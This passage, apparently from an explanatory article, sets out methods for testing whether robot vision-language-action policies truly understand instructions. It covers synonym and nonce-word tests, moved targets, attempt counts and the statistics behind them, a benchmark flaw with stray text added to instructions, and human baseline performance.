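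| Use of the instruction | Instruction removed | Other request, same scene | Target moved | Synonym | Nonce word | New combination | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Usual task | Usual task | Depends on vision | Usual task | Usual task | Usual task | Whatever the scene suggests |
| Task code | No clear target | Right if trained | Depends on vision | Nearest trained task | Nearest trained task | Nearest trained task | Depends on vision |
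| Single words tied to movements | No clear target | Right if the layout is familiar | Old place | Right if the word resembles a trained one | No clear target | Right if the layout is familiar | Wrong |
| General use | No clear target | Right | Right | Right | No clear target | Right | Right |

"Depends on vision" means that the agent may or may not use its camera to find the object, whatever it does with the words.

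In every column, at least one of the other agents can match the agent that uses language generally. An agent that ignores its instructions passes the synonym test because the reworded instruction still asks for the usual task. An agent that uses language as a code passes the test with another request if it was trained on that request, as in LIBERO-Goal. An agent that ties words to movements can even handle a new combination if the objects are where they were in training.

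Making two changes at once is more informative than making one. If the request is a new combination and the target is also in a new place, an agent that ignores instructions does the usual task, an agent that uses language as a code has no entry for the request, and an agent with memorised movements reaches for the wrong spot. Only an agent that uses language generally should succeed regularly. But a failure has many possible causes, so testers also need to make each change separately to find out which one the agent can't handle. Neither change tests wording. That requires a synonym and a nonce word in the same position in the sentence.

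### A protocol for a kitchen robot

A robot that puts things away might receive requests that combine four colours (red, blue, green and yellow), four objects (cup, bowl, jug and box) and three places (tray, shelf and basket), which makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 requests. Its engineers could hold out every request for the red cup, blue bowl, green jug or yellow box and train it on the other 36. Each colour and each object would still occur in nine of the training requests.

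Every training scene contains several objects in random positions, so the robot needs the instruction to identify its task. Each request occurs in many layouts. The engineers keep one part of the table empty during training and later place the moved targets there.

A test scene for the red cup contains a red cup, a red bowl, a blue cup and a green box. A robot that picks at random chooses the red cup 25% of the time, and one that understands only the colour or only the noun chooses it 50% of the time. The table lists the requests to make in this scene.

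| Request | Choice expected from general use |
|---|---|
| "Put the red cup on the tray" | Red cup |
| "Put the red mug on the tray" | Red cup |
| "Put the red dax on the tray" | Red cup or red bowl, about equally |
| "Put the cup on the tray" | Red cup or blue cup, about equally |
| "Put the blue mug on the tray" | Blue cup |
| "Put the red cup on the tray" and two unrelated words | Red cup |
| No instruction | No consistent choice |

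Testers run each request with the cup in a familiar place and again in the part of the table that was empty in training. They also run a trained request, such as one for the blue cup, with its target in the new area. If the robot can't complete the trained request there, the position is too hard for the arm, and a failure with the red cup there is little evidence about how the robot uses language.

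Before testing whether an agent understands a word, researchers should check that the task depends on that word. Kurihara and Sunamoto removed the phrase that says which bowl to take from each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial instructions. Completion fell to 20% or less on four tasks and by 26 points on a fifth, and it changed by no more than 2 points on the other five. Even a large drop doesn't show that the task depends on each word in the phrase. On the task with a bowl in the top drawer of a cabinet, completion was 20% without the phrase, but 93% with a made-up word in place of "wooden cabinet" and 96% with a synonym. The robot needed some word in that position, but almost any word would do, so its success with the synonym isn't evidence that it understood the synonym.

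The synonym also has to be clear. Kurihara and Sunamoto asked the pretrained vision-language model that the policy is based on which bowl the edited instruction meant, and it favoured the correct bowl in 199 of 200 cases (50 of them didn't depend on the synonym). Ambiguity therefore probably doesn't explain the robot's failures.

### Scoring choice and completion

The tester scores choice by the first object the gripper closes on, and completion by whether the requested object is on the tray at the end. Both scores are shares of all attempts. The tester also reports how often the robot completes the task after a correct choice.

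A score based on distance needs a limit that the tester sets in advance. With a 10 cm limit, Kurihara and Sunamoto's robot almost never went to the bowl on the cabinet when given nonce words. With a 15 cm limit, it seemed to go there in about half the attempts, but the arm had only drifted towards the bowl.

The tester should also let the robot act. An easier test compares the movement a policy predicts from a recorded image with the correct one, but it can miss improvements. Kurihara and Sunamoto copied some weights from a policy they had trained to handle more words into a policy without that training. The second policy's score on recorded images changed by at most about 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1, but when the robot acted, task completion with four unfamiliar synonyms rose by 23 to 29.5 points.

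### Checking that the word causes the choice

A robot that passes these tests might still be responding to something other than the intended word. To check, the engineers can change the robot's internal representation of that word and leave the rest of the input alone. For example, they can give the robot the instruction "put the blue cup on the tray", replace the vectors for "blue" with those for "red", and count how often it goes to the red cup.

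Kurihara and Sunamoto replaced landmark words in this way and redirected nearly every attempt. This shows that the word caused the choice, but an agent using a task code could respond similarly if the new vectors select another trained behaviour. In the kitchen test, the replacement turns a trained request into one for the red cup, which the engineers held out of training, so the agent has no stored behaviour for that request.

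A stricter version takes the vectors for "red" from another request, such as "put the red box on the shelf". If "red" makes the same contribution in both requests, its vectors should still send the robot to the red cup. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a transformer's vector for a word also contains information about the words around it.

The engineers need controls to check whether the act of replacing vectors affects completion. Kurihara and Sunamoto tried replacing the original word's vectors with averaged versions of them, and replacing the same number of vectors elsewhere in the input. Neither clearly affected completion.

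The effect of removing words also depends on where they are removed. Removing the landmark phrase from the instruction itself reduced completion of the stove task to zero. But when all the instruction's words were hidden from the part of the network that generates movements, the robot still completed the task in 45 of 50 attempts, compared with 49 normally. An earlier part of the network, the connector, had probably already mixed the words' information into the vectors for the images, so the robot could still use it.

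### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose the robot chooses the red cup in 50 of 50 attempts when the request says "cup", and in 45 of 50 when it says "mug". A standard test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of attempts, and p is the rate for all attempts together. With p = 0.95, the standard error is 0.044, and z is 0.10 / 0.044, or about 2.3. Kurihara and Sunamoto required a z of at least 3, which occurs by chance in about 3 of every 1,000 comparisons. By that standard, the test has not established a difference between "cup" and "mug".

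It has not established invariance either. A 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 1 to 21 points. Even if the robot had succeeded 50 times out of 50 with both words, the true rates could differ by about 7 points. The uncertainty is larger with fewer attempts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%.

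To show invariance, the tester has to decide how large a difference would matter and then make enough attempts to rule out a difference of that size. The table gives the approximate number of attempts needed for an 80% chance of reaching each result. The last three rows assume that the true rates are equal and require the whole 95% interval to lie within the stated margin.

| Aim | Attempts per wording |
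|---|---|
| Detect 90% against 100%, with z of at least 3 | 140 |
| Detect 60% against 70%, with z of at least 3 | 670 |
| Show a difference under 10 points, both rates near 95% | 100 |
| Show a difference under 5 points, both rates near 95% | 400 |
| Show a difference under 5 points, both rates near 50% | 2,100 |

Fifty attempts are therefore enough to detect a collapse, but not to show that two wordings work equally well. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses ten attempts per task, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 attempts for conclusions about a single task.

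More attempts with the same word don't show that the robot can handle other words. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point about unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters rather than the number of attempts. On Kurihara and Sunamoto's cabinet task, completion ranged from 27 to 46 out of 50 across five synonyms. That is a spread of 19, while chance would typically produce a spread of about 8. A claim about synonyms in general needs dozens of them, even if each gets only a few attempts.

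The kitchen test also has this weakness, since its 12 held-out requests contain only four new pairs of colour and object. The engineers could test all 16 pairs by training four copies of the robot, each with a different set of four pairs held out.

Testers can reduce the number of attempts they need by using the same starting positions for both wordings, so that a difficult layout affects both equally. They can also check the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear, using a sequential test that allows for repeated checking. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines such a test with scores that give credit for partial progress. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports a case in which partial credit reduced the number of attempts from 80 to 18. For questions about language, testers should still report separately whether the robot chose the right object, because it can earn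 a lot of partial credit while handling the wrong cup.

### Stray text and other hidden conditions

A large sample doesn't help if the robot receives the wrong text. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, examined LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark in which Fei and colleagues altered cameras, lighting and wording. In 8,493 of its 10,030 test cases, the software had added simulation settings to the end of the instruction. For example, a request to put the alphabet soup in the basket ended with "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381".

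Ide and colleagues removed this text and retested ten models in the same scenes. Eight models' success rates changed by at most 8.2 points on any suite. The other two, both versions of SmolVLA, improved by 17.7 to 51.7 points. One of them, SmolVLA-LP, which had been fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data, rose from 7.3% to 59.0% on the Object suite, moving from 36.5 points below π0 to 12.4 points above it.

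Most of the drop caused by stray text remained when the text contained no numbers. In a smaller sample, SmolVLA-LP scored 62.3% with clean instructions and 11.3% when ordinary filler words replaced the settings. On the standard Object tasks, just two neutral words lowered its score by 76 points.

When Ide and colleagues gave both SmolVLA models the instruction for another LIBERO-Goal task, the models nevertheless usually did that task and never the original one. But adding two neutral words lowered their success by more than 50 points. A code that depends on the exact training sentences would produce both results, although the experiment doesn't rule out other causes, such as sensitivity to input length.

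Ide and colleagues also moved the target in LIBERO-Object by 4 to 12 cm. To ensure the new positions were feasible, they kept only those where a separate policy succeeded at least 75% of the time. They then varied the execution horizon, which is the number of predicted actions a robot carries out before it takes a new observation. The table shows success at each model's default horizon and at a horizon of ten.

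| Model | Default horizon | Default: usual place | Default: target moved | Ten actions: usual place | Ten actions: target moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 50 | 70.5% | 8.6% | 87.3% | 12.9% |
| π0.5 | 50 | 85.7% | 40.2% | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLA | 50 | 74.8% | 13.3% | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 50 | 87.2% | 16.4% | 98.5% | 61.0% |
| X-VLA | 30 | 99.0% | 22.3% | 97.8% | 22.1% |

π0.5 seems to have mostly memorised the target's usual position when it runs with the default horizon, but the same weights usually handle a new position with the shorter horizon. X-VLA scores about as well as π0.5 when the target is in its usual position, but it usually fails with either horizon when the target is somewhere new.

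The 89.5% is consistent with the finding in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that π0.5 usually returned to a target's old place. That study swapped the target with another object, so the target often moved much farther, and its old place held something else to grasp. A robot that goes to a remembered place and then corrects its aim could succeed after a shift of 8 cm and still fail after a swap. The kitchen test should therefore move the target a long way and put another object in its old place.

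Further training can also change the result without changing the standard score. On one task, after additional fine-tuning, π0.5's success rate stayed at 100% with the target in its usual place but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% with the target moved. Ide and colleagues ask researchers to report the starting states, the exact text the model received, the execution horizon and control rate, the action format and time limit, how they paired attempts, and how they chose the model version and settings.

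### Could a larger table pass?

An agent could in principle handle any finite set of requests by looking them up in a table. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses a thought experiment of this kind to argue that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence. Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) describes Block's machine as storing a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour, so that it would converse perfectly by looking up its answers.

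In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque imagines someone who can't add but has a book listing the sum of every possible set of twenty ten-digit numbers. The book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. A pamphlet with a single-digit addition table and a few rules for carrying would give the same answers, and Levesque argues that a person who learned those rules would really be adding.

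In the kitchen test, the evidence comes from the 12 requests that the engineers held out, because training gave the robot no table entries for them. The total number of requests isn't evidence, since a table could easily hold all 48. With a larger vocabulary, the number of possible requests also becomes evidence against a table. Twenty verbs, 30 adjectives, 500 objects and 50 places are only 600 words, but they make 15 million requests and 225 trillion sequences of two requests. A table with a billion entries would cover less than a thousandth of one percent of those sequences.

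Testers can't try every feasible request, but they can draw a random sample. Shieber calculates that if an agent can handle at most half of all requests, the chance that it gets more than three quarters of k random ones right is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 requests. The sample has to be random because requests that testers make up are likely to resemble those in the training data.

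This argument rules out a table of whole requests, but not smaller tables inside the agent. A robot could store a separate routine for each of the 10,000 verb-object pairs and apply a general rule only to adjectives. To detect that, the tester also has to hold out verb-object pairs.

### Pretraining and new words

A pretrained model's training data may already contain the "new" combinations in a test. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) tested for this by replacing words in a text benchmark for compositional generalisation with words that pretrained models had never seen. The pretrained models' scores dropped sharply, while models without pretraining did about as well as before. So part of the pretrained models' success came from familiarity with the words, although a model may also score badly on a new string because it has no useful vector for it.

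Whether it matters that the test words appeared in a robot's pretraining data depends on the claim. If the robot draws on its pretraining to treat a mug as a kind of cup, it is using language in the way Luketina and colleagues hoped for. But showing that the robot learned from its own demonstrations how to combine words requires testing it with words it couldn't have encountered before.

The engineers can invent words. For example, they can make an object with an unusual shape, call it a "dax", and teach the robot only "put the dax on the tray". They then ask it to put the dax on the shelf, or ask for the blue dax when there are two. They can also teach a rule, such as "fep" after a noun meaning to turn the object upside down, and test it on objects that never appeared with "fep" in training. Lake and Baroni took this further in a text-only task by giving the words new meanings in every episode.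 A failure would be ambiguous, since a robot might be poor at learning new words from a few demonstrations but good at combining those it knows.

### Clumsiness

A robot may understand a request and still drop the cup, so failing a task doesn't always mean it misunderstood. Scoring which object the robot chooses separately from whether it completes the task removes much of this problem, but the arm may also fail to reach the object it was heading for. π0.5's results with two execution horizons show how much a setting unrelated to language can affect performance.

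Clumsiness can't explain a failure that occurs with only one of two wordings, though. If the robot starts from the same positions and puts the red cup on the tray when asked to move the "cup", but drops it when asked to move the "mug", it has the skill and the wording interferes with it. General use therefore requires a high choice score, and completion must also be about as reliable when the wording changes.

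### How well people do

People make mistakes on these tests too, so it is unreasonable to require a perfect score. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) recruited 30 people online and taught them an invented language like the one in Lake and Baroni's later study, with words for coloured circles and operations on them. Participants saw two examples of each operation, and the examples stayed on the screen during the test so they didn't have to rely on memory.

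People gave exactly the right answer 84.3% of the time for single operations and 76.0% for combinations of operations. On an instruction longer than any they had studied, they scored 72.5%. These figures exclude people who failed attention checks or didn't finish the study phase in time. With everyone included, the score on single operations was 72.0%. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never scored above 2.5%.

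People's errors followed patterns. In about a quarter of them, people translated each word into one circle, as if the language had no operations. They also often left the order unchanged when interpreting the word that reverses its two parts. An agent that uses language generally could make similar mistakes, which differ from the mistakes of an agent that always repeats one trained task.

A human-like score doesn't prove general use either. Lake and Baroni's later network gave the systematic answer in 82.4% of sampled answers, about as often as people did, but they had trained it on a mixture of correct answers and human-like errors at about the rates they had seen in people. The best standard for a robot is how people perform on the same requests in the same scenes, including the kinds of mistakes they make.

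A nonce-word test should also use only objects whose names the robot already knows, because people tend to assume that an unknown word refers to the thing that has no name yet. In a second experiment, Lake and colleagues taught people that "dax" meant red, then asked for a "zup" with only red and blue available. Eighteen of 22 chose a single blue circle. Similarly, if the kitchen scene contained one strange gadget, a robot that took "dax" to mean the gadget would be making a sensible guess.
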